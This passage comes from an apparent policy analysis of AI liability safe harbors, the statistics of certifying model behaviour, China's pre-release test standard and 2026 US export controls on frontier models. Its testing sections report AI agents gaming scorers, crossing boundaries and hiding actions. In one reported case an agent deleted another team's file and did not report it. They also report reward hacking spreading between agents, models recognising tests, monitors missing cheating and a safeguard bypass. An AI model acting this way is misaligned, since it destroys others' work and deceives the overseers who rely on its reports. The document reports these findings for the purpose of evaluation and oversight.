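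The company loses even this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. A judge would therefore have to form a view on recklessness before deciding whether the jury could hear about the verification, even though recklessness may be what the plaintiff is trying to prove.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. That may be long enough to learn whether companies want to take part, but few lawsuits over verified models are likely to have reached a jury by then.

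Virginia has only ordered a study. According to Fathom (2026), Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the measure in April after votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) gave the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science until 1 November to report on whether an IVO framework was feasible, including whether the risks could be measured and what the scheme would cost. The mandate does not mention protection from lawsuits. In *Delegate*, Kutner (2026) reported that the sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, predicted in October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects a bill on licensing IVOs early in 2027 if the study works as intended.

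### Illinois's shield for catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, dealt with much larger harms. It applied to developers of frontier models, which it defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A frontier developer that had published two documents would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or something the AI did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

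Oddly, these thresholds would have exposed a developer to claims for all the damage if an AI acting alone carried out a cyberattack that did $900 million of property damage, but protected the developer if the damage reached $1 billion. The most likely justification is the fear of ruinous liability that also motivated the SAFETY Act, but SB 3444 provided no insurance or fund from which victims could collect.

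The first of the two documents was a safety protocol. It had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, what level of risk would lead it to act, and how it would reduce the risk. The bill did not set that level. The protocol also had to explain "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer that used none could say so. The developer had to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, which seems to mean that it would not have lost its protection by ignoring the protocol afterwards. The second document, a transparency report, had to summarise the test results and the developer's response to any risks it found. The developer needed neither document if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

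A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The federal option was the closest thing to an outside check in SB 3444, but the protection did not depend on the agency's findings.

OpenAI supported the bill. In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the company argued the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a different one, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for some harms to children.

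The law professors Munis interviewed were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law usually disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities. Lior added that it would be very hard to prove a company did something intentionally with AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the bill required very little in exchange for nearly total protection.

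A plaintiff who proved recklessness could have overcome the shield. But recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, and a developer that tests less knows about fewer risks. The California committee had raised a similar objection to the first version of SB 813.

By early June, OpenAI's proposals went further than SB 3444. According to Fathom, they would have developers hire outside auditors, with a federal body setting the audit methods. Illinois then enacted a different bill, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, from 2028, have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.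 The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue. The only safe harbor that Davis Wright Tremaine describes lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, provided that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. The audit is therefore mandatory, but it does not earn a developer protection from lawsuits.

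### What published documents are worth

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or the RISE Act, proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. To qualify, a developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, performance and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it would not block claims for fraud. The bill set 1 December 2025 as its effective date, but Congress had not passed it by then.

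| Bill | Outside check | Harm covered | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Verification by a licensed IVO | Injury or property damage from a verified risk | The company must report material changes in risk to the IVO |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None required | Catastrophes above the bill's thresholds | New documents are needed only if the developer foresees a material difference |
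| RISE Act | None | Errors in a professional's work for a client | The developer has 30 days to update its documents |

Rewarding published documents, as Illinois would, has practical advantages. A developer could qualify as soon as the law took effect, while Ohio would first have to write rules and license IVOs, which would then have to verify systems. Publishing a document also costs less than months of outside testing, which matters to a small company. A judge can usually establish whether a document was on a website on a given date more easily than whether an injury arose from a verified risk.

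The low cost is less of an advantage if the company would have published the documents anyway. California already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and SB 3444 treated compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with its own terms. Illinois would have given up its residents' claims against those developers in return for almost nothing new. The RISE Act is also less clear than it looks, because a model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", and a court might have to compare the cards of a whole industry.

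The more serious objection is that a document can be complete and accurate while the system it describes behaves badly. Suppose a company discloses that its software misses one in ten fractures on X-rays. If the company meets the other conditions and is not reckless, the RISE Act protects it each time a doctor relies on the software and the software misses a fracture. In Ohio, an IVO could refuse to verify the same software until it missed fewer fractures.

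Still, the doctor can respond to the published figure by checking the X-ray again or choosing another product, and a patient can sue a doctor who carelessly does neither. This makes the RISE Act easier to defend than SB 3444. The Act would not protect the hospital chatbot that patients consult directly, because no professional can catch its errors before they reach the patient. This defense weakens as systems do more of the work themselves, since a doctor cannot correct an error they have no chance to notice. It also fails for the first month after an update, when the developer is still immune but the documents may describe a version the doctor no longer uses.

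Nobody is in the doctor's position under SB 3444. People cannot protect themselves from a biological weapon by reading a developer's safety protocol. Published documents can still help regulators and plaintiffs hold a company to its promises, but a legislature can require publication without giving up anyone's claims in return, as Illinois did in SB 315.

SB 315's audits do not fully answer the objection either, because an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework without testing whether the model is safe. Fathom wants IVOs to test the models with their own tools, which it compares to crash-testing a car instead of auditing the manufacturer's paperwork. Fathom would make this testing mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage, where legal clarity would be one incentive to take part. SB 3444, by contrast, would have offered its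 protection for catastrophes without requiring any outside test.

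## What tests can show about a model's behaviour

Under Ohio's bill, certifiers would supply measurable targets, and Fathom wants them to test models with their own tools. Both proposals assume that certifiers can use tests to predict how often a system will misbehave. Results that the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026 can be used to check that assumption. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) cheat on ordinary work.

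*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The company pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

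OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company choosing an agent can use these figures as they are, because no plausible measurement error would explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A certifier needs more precision, because it must sign a statement such as "this agent cheats in fewer than 5% of runs", which a court may later rely on. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, the range of true rates that fit the results, as 1.2% to 7.8%. A certifier could therefore sign "below 8%" for that model but not "below 5%", even though its measured rate was 4.1%.

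### How many runs a limit requires

The simplest case is a system that passes every run. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. A certifier who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the certifier can put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

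| Limit on the failure rate | Clean independent runs needed | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 1 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and gives the figure of 299. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the figure of three billion. The last column matters for any service with many users, because even a failure rate of 0.01% means 100,000 failures over a billion conversations.

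The support chatbot in the Ohio example had a target of one harmful reply per 10,000 crisis conversations, or 0.01%. An IVO would need about 30,000 test conversations with no harmful replies to confirm that the chatbot met this target. Even a chatbot that failed half as often as the target allows would average 1.5 failures in that many conversations, with only a 22% chance of having none. To avoid turning away good systems, the IVO would have to allow some failures and run a longer test.

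The test becomes longer still when a system is only slightly better than the limit. Suppose a certifier wants to confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, and it keeps observing a rate of 0.8%. The standard error of that rate is √(0.008 × 0.992 / n), and the 95% upper limit is about 1.645 standard errors above the observed rate. The certifier needs that margin to be no more than 0.2 percentage points:

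1.645 × √(0.008 × 0.992 / n) ≤ 0.002

This gives n ≈ 5,400. The more exact Clopper–Pearson method, used in much of the recent work on certifying AI, raises the figure to nearly 7,000. At an observed rate of 0.9%, the simpler formula gives about 24,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems trained by trial and error, and suggests adding runs only while the early results leave certification achievable. The certifier would have to set the rules for adding runs in advance, because a developer that could keep testing until the figures happened to look good would pass too often.

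All of these numbers hold only if runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to go the same way. If an agent cheats 20% of the time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the other 24, its average rate is 0.8%. Thousands of repeats would measure that average very precisely, but it would still depend on which scenarios the tester chose. The agent would cheat 20% of the time for a customer whose tasks were all like the one where it cheats.

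Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 5,400 runs spread over 25 scenarios, m is 216. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 44 and the 5,400 runs are equivalent to about 123 independent ones. The certifier would need new scenarios to improve much on this, because at that correlation, any number of runs of the same 25 scenarios is equivalent to at most 125 independent runs. With 25 scenarios, it could sign a statement about how an agent behaves in those situations. A statement about office work in general, with a limit as tight as 1%, could take thousands of scenarios sampled from real work.

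### What a certifier could certify

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, sorts AI assessments by how specific they are. It considers assessment against a defined benchmark or requirement especially suited to triggering concrete consequences, including control of market access (CDT, 2025). But some kinds of behaviour are much easier to define and count than others.

| Object of the certificate | What a certifier can measure now | Main limitation |
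|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a narrow task | Error rate on cases with known answers | Other kinds of cases may have a higher error rate |
| Refusal of listed requests | Share of attempts that get a harmful answer | Attackers can try again and invent new wording |
| Responses to a user in crisis | Share of simulated conversations with a harmful reply | Graders must agree on what is harmful, and simulated users may differ from real ones |
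| Rate of deception | Share of staged tasks in which the model misleads someone | Few scenarios, and graders may miss some deception |
| Absence of rare catastrophic behaviour | Very little | A clean result is likely even if the danger is real |
| Company procedures | Whether the company follows its own rules | The system may behave badly anyway |

For a narrow task, the certifier collects cases with known answers, such as X-rays that specialists have already diagnosed, and counts the errors. Even then, the certificate holds only for similar cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models that answered a question only when their stated confidence was above a threshold. A model earned a certificate if its error rate on those answers was provably below a limit. With a limit of 20%, Qwen2.5-14B earned one on a set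 of science questions and then got 8.1% of its answers wrong. With a limit of 10%, no model earned a certificate on any set, partly because the samples were too small for such a strict limit. When thresholds chosen on the science questions were used on a set that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, one model exceeded the 20% limit by 10.8 percentage points and another by 29.6.

These were small models, and stronger ones make fewer errors. But even more accurate models still need testing on the kinds of cases the service will handle. For example, a hospital can learn little about how well software reads children's X-rays from a certificate based on tests with adults' X-rays.

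A certifier can also count refusals if it defines which requests it will send. *Lumos* (2025) treats this as a sampling problem. The certifier defines a distribution of prompts, draws from it at random, scores each response and calculates a confidence interval. It could then certify, for example, that the system responds safely to at least 99% of a given type of harmful request.

But people who want harmful answers do not stop at one request. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of at least one success. A certificate for refusals should therefore state how many attempts it allows for. Stronger guarantees exist, but they take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certificates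 that cover every alteration of a prompt within set limits. Certifying 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

Grading crisis responses and deception requires more judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already reports tests of both, including mental-health conversations with simulated users and checks on whether the model deceives people about its coding work or when its search tool is broken. An IVO could run similar tests, but it would first have to define failure. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user a helpline number and then changes the subject, one psychologist may call the reply acceptable and another harmful. A stricter grader would find more failures in the same conversations, so a limit of one in 10,000 is meaningful only once the IVO has set the grading rules.

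When a test is for deception, the grader may also miss failures. The British government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in long records of what agents did. The institute treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. A certifier needs an upper bound, so it would have to estimate how many cases its monitor misses and add them to the count. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a low rate harder to trust.

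Ordinary sampling cannot rule out rare catastrophic behaviour. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. If a certifier thought the two rates equally likely, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, would lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the worse rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the other again half of it, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of the worse rate.

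Skilled attackers can learn more about a model than a fixed list of prompts can reveal. If a campaign of attacks would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, Kaur calculates that one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rates above. Those percentages are illustrative, and a certifier would need to find the real ones by trying the same attacks on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Another method, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), steers a model towards harmful output to prove a minimum probability of harm. That minimum could justify refusing a certificate, but granting one requires a maximum probability.

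For ordinary software, testers can avoid the three billion runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with mathematical proof, so that the tester needs to sample only the inputs that the proof does not cover. A certifier can apply the same idea to an AI service where ordinary code restricts what the model can do. If the payment software rejects every transfer above $500, the certifier can check that rule directly, without estimating how often the model would attempt a larger transfer.

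A company's procedures are easier to check than most of its model's behaviour, and Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to check them. Procedures matter most where behaviour tests are weakest, because a company that monitors its system and can shut it down quickly may limit a harm that no test predicted. But they cannot replace a behaviour test where one is possible. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how a company builds its system and what the system does.

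### The model and the service around it

People rarely use a model on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a service that can change its behaviour while the model stays the same, including the developer's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, search sources, tools, memory and limits on use. A failure rate therefore applies to the particular arrangement of these parts that was tested.

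Test results can depend heavily on which safeguards are in place. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of requests for help in evading biological screening. Every variant refused these requests when it had the full safeguards of the public product. An early variant without the separate filters rarely refused, so the model itself was contributing little to the protection. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

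A certifier that tested only the public product would have passed the early version and missed the weakness. That may be acceptable if the certificate covers only the public product, but it would be a serious mistake if the developer also supplied the unfiltered model to other companies, or if the filters could fail. Testing without safeguards, however, can make a service look worse than it is. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled to find out what the models could do, and warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

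Instructions can matter as much as filters. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without any warning, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more when warned, so a developer cannot assume that a cautious instruction will help. A hospital that rewrites the developer's instructions may also get a different failure rate from the certified one.

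A model's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for a single agent therefore supports a certificate only for an agent working alone, and the certifier has to test the whole team if a company plans to deploy one.

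A usable certificate would have to specify the model version, instructions, tools and safeguards, and the legal protection would have to apply only while the company kept to them. Otherwise, a company could earn protection with a carefully restricted service and then use that protection for a less restricted one.

### What an auditor needs to see

To check any of this, an auditor needs more than a customer's account. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each requiring more access:

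1. **Limited.** Over a few weeks to a few months, auditors test a system through its software interface. They can try several versions, switch filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. They also see a small amount of internal information.
2. **Moderate.** Over months, auditors gain partial access to the model's inner workings, read internal safety documents and interview staff. They also repeat some of the company's own tests.
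3. **High.** Over several years, auditors have full access to all models, monitor changes continuously and can examine any part of the company.
4. **Very high.** Several independent teams look for deliberate deception, with checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections.

In January 2026 only the first level was ready for use. Brundage and colleagues expected the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

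SecureBio had 18 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, close to the pace of the first level. That was long enough to find the missing refusals and test a replacement. This much testing may be enough for a narrow chatbot certificate, provided the auditor tests the same system the public receives. Auditors largely take the company's word for that at the first level, but at the second they could compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models.

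Auditors at the first two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and protection from lawsuits is such an incentive. But the levels designed to deal with deception were not ready. The law can partly make up for this by letting injured people overcome the protection by showing such deception, as in Ohio's HB 628. That helps only if somebody discovers the deception, so the certifier should at least keep a record of exactly what it tested and what the company told it.

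Access is a problem in less adversarial settings too. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), lists access to information among the main difficulties facing companies that assess AI, along with quality, skills and innovation.

### Whether certification can start now

The case for starting now is that a certifier can measure one behaviour without understanding everything about a model. If a company wants a certificate for reading adult chest X-rays, or for refusing a defined class of requests, the certifier can set a limit, calculate the sample size and run the test. Kaur calculates that a few hundred prompts are enough to give useful evidence about harms that occur around 1% of the time, and rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A test of 30,000 conversations is also feasible. Since September 2024,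 Gray Swan has collected 8.5 million conversations with 147 models from public attack competitions, an average of about 58,000 per model, although contestants trying to break a model are not typical users.

Sceptics doubt that the tests measure the right thing. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and adds that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford say in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) that better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed. The cybersecurity study gives a concrete reason for doubt. Its automatic scoring passed the models on 41.5% of tasks on average, but Kouremetis found that they had solved only 26.1% without cheating, an error that a larger sample would not have corrected.

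This objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model is honest or safe. It is weaker when specialists can check each answer, such as a reading of an X-ray, or when people can read every flagged conversation. In those cases a certifier can measure how often its graders are wrong and tighten the limit to allow for their errors. Such narrow certificates seem feasible now, at least for failures that are common enough to be counted.

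A certificate can also be too narrow to be useful. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow certificate would be worse if it carried broad legal protection, because people injured in untested ways would lose their claims. Ohio's bill avoids this by limiting its presumption to verified risks.

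The same reasoning is a strong argument against giving companies legal protection when their models cause catastrophes. Adding an outside test to Illinois's SB 3444 would not have solved the problem, because passing a test is such weak evidence about events that rare. A certifier could have checked the safeguards and the company's procedures, but it could not have certified that the model would never cause a catastrophe.

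## Tests before release in China and the United States

China already requires some generative AI services to pass a behaviour test with numerical pass marks before they can operate. A company that wants to offer the public a service able to influence opinion must assess its safety and file it with the regulator before launch. The United States has no equivalent law, but in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. It did not publish a test that the models had to pass.

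In both countries the company gains access to the market, but neither the Chinese standard nor the American order on early government access gives it a defence against an injured user's lawsuit.

### China's question banks

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets China's current pass marks. This national standard, also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, whether users reach them through a chat window or a programming interface. Its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, required companies to submit an assessment report when they filed a service under the country's Interim Measures on generative AI. A company building on someone else's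 foundation model had to use one its developer had already filed, so developers needed to file even if they sold only to other businesses.

To test a model's answers, a company goes through four steps:

1. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 listed risks, covering every language the service supports and every kind of content it produces.
2. It builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions the model should refuse, and the other holds questions it should answer.
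3. It draws random samples from the banks, puts the questions to the model and scores the replies.
4. It updates the banks at least once a month, and assesses the service again after any important change to the model.

The main bank gets two checks, one by people and one by software that looks for keywords or classifies the content.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures a passing service can have |
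|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 bad answers |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 bad answers |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The last check stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything difficult, which would otherwise be the easiest way to avoid bad answers.

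The assessment also covers training data. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", the standard's word for material that is undesirable but not necessarily unlawful.

### What a passing service may still get wrong

With the smallest samples, a service could fail on 230 of 2,600 replies, or nearly one in ten, and still pass. That looks far more lenient than the limit in the Ohio example, which allowed the support chatbot only one harmful reply per 10,000 crisis conversations.

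The two limits measure different things, though. China's test questions concentrate on known risks, while most people use a chatbot for ordinary requests. The 90% mark also applies to the model's output before any further processing, whereas the public service must check what users type and can filter the model's answers. Users may therefore see far fewer bad answers than the test allows, but the test does not measure how many.

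A single overall mark also doesn't show which risks the failures fall under. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of the 31 risks, and a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 questions about it. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer to all ten would use only a tenth of its allowed failures and could still pass. The standard calls for extra protection "appropriate to the level of risk" when a service offers medical information or psychological counselling, but it gives no figure. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this problem, provided the company wrote many more questions on health, because ten or twenty answers are too few to support a strict limit.

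Political content gets more weight. Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism and harming the national image, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. Each of the eight needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for danger to health. Another nine risks concern discrimination and also need at least 50 questions each.

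A general chatbot cannot easily avoid politics by refusing to discuss it. The bank of questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and the answers must also be acceptable under the political rules. The chatbot could still refuse some of these questions. If only 20 of the 500 questions concerned the political system, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that refused all 12 would still be within its allowance of 15 refusals. A specialised model can leave out subjects unrelated to its field, but those subjects then go into the bank of questions it should refuse, so a hospital's symptom chatbot would have to decline to discuss the political system.

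Whoever writes a behaviour test decides what behaviour it requires. The same method can check equally well whether a chatbot encourages self-harm and whether it repeats the government's account of history.

### Who marks the answers

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside agency. A company that assessed itself would have written the questions, decided what counted as a bad answer and marked the replies. Its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part had to sign the report, though one person could hold two of these roles. The 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, who could use the same method to check the company's results.

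The rules changed less than the new version's length suggests. The thresholds of 90%, 95% and 5% are the same. TC260 had asked for three samples of 1,000 answers each, one judged by people, one by keyword and one by a classification model. The new standard combines the two automatic checks, so the maximum number of bad answers allowed across the samples falls from 300 in 3,000 to 200 in 2,000.

Some requirements became looser. The 2024 document told companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets each company set its own limits. The 90% mark is in the main text of the new standard, but the marks for refusals appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

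It is also unclear how strictly the pass marks apply. Under the 2024 document, a company that missed some requirements could report that it had "partially" met them, describe what it had done and give a plan for meeting the rest. The document does not say whether the regulator had to reject such a filing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. Some of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

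### The American order on early access

The Chinese test mostly covers the content a service produces, while the American government in 2026 was concerned with what a model could help someone do, especially in hacking. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

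Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. That release would be limited, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if large developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. The order gave agencies until 1 August to define a covered model.

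### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers linked to China. The letter to Anthropic covered access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States.

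Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the models' full cyber abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so on 12 June it switched both models off for everyone.

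On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. DW reported that the department had lifted the controls by the evening of 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The public had been without it for 19 days.

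The legal basis for the letter was weak. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable sees only the reply, not the model's code or numerical weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

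Harvard Law Review doubts that it would be enough for the department to argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its replies. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished programs. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be odd if the department already had it. The firm still sees a factual basis for the department's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models.

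Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter before it went out and that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

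### Licensing without a published standard

On the day the department partly relaxed its controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The company said the government had asked it to do this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that these two episodes proved the June order had really set up involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument most fully. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the government set standards, choose early users and decide when the public gets a model. A company that has watched a competitor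 lose its best product will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, quotes two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

The critics' description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The order's disclaimer applies only to the order, whereas the department relied on export law. OpenAI's statement shows that the government's wishes changed its launch, but it doesn't show that fear of export controls was the reason. Two launches are weak evidence for a permanent system. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, but Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that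 it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Even if this is licensing, it does not produce a certificate, because the government has published no standard that a model must meet. When the government cleared GPT-5.6, the public learned that officials no longer objected to the model, but not what it had done to satisfy them. A hospital could not use that clearance to choose a chatbot, and a court could learn little from it about whether the developer had taken care.

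There are reasons for some secrecy. A developer could train a model to pass a published cyber test, and a detailed account of a new way to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the procedure and the grounds for refusing release. China publishes its pass marks even though each company writes its own questions.

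The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It objects to the lack of limits, which it says could let an administration give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. China publishes its political demands in its rules. A secret American demand would be harder to find and challenge, although the Center offers no evidence that officials have made one.

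### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

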